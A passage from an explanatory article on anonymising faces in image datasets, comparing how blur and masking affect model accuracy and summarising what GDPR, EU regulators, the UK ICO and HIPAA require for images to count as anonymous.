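On ImageNet, every method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and blur lowered it the most. This does not fit the paper's general conclusion that blur preserves the most accuracy and masking the least. That order holds for body pose, where every method lowered accuracy by about two points and masking lowered it by 0.7 points more than blur.

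Some of these gaps may be due to chance. The researchers also trained a model on captioned pictures and tested it on tasks it was not specifically trained for. Its accuracy on traffic signs rose by 3.5 points when faces in the training pictures were blurred and fell by 2.6 when they were masked, although faces have nothing to do with reading traffic signs. If chance can cause changes that large, differences of a few tenths of a point on ImageNet mean little.

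For general object recognition, a dataset publisher gains no measurable accuracy by choosing blur over a black box. The results do not apply to tasks that use the face itself, such as recognising expressions or following a driver's gaze, because a black box or a single block removes the facial detail those tasks depend on.

### What data protection law requires

The test in data protection law is broader than any of these proofs, because it covers the whole picture and everyone who might see it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, but a picture is personal data if somebody could identify the person in it. Under Recital 26, organisations have to consider all the means that they or anyone else would be reasonably likely to use to identify the person, taking into account the cost, the time, the available technology and how it is developing.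 An organisation that relies on pixelation therefore has to consider neural networks trained on pixelated faces.

In *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), the EU's national regulators ask whether anyone can still single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. A solid box over a face may leave all three possible if the person's red jacket appears in another photograph with their name.

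Whether data count as personal can depend on who holds them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A company that blurs faces but keeps the originals still holds personal data. To count as anonymous, a picture on a public website has to keep its subject unidentifiable to everyone who can open it, including relatives and colleagues.

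In its 2025 guidance on anonymisation, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone but starts without prior knowledge of them. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records, but has no special skills and does not break the law. Viewers recognise people they know far better than they recognise strangers, so a publisher also needs to consider an intruder who knows the subject.

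Under the US HIPAA privacy rule, a hospital can de-identify health records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including full-face photographs "and any comparable images". Otherwise, an expert has to determine that the risk of identification is very small. The rule does not set a block size, blur width or ε at which a photograph stops being comparable, so a hospital that wants to release pixelated portraits would need an expert's assessment or a generous solid box over each face.
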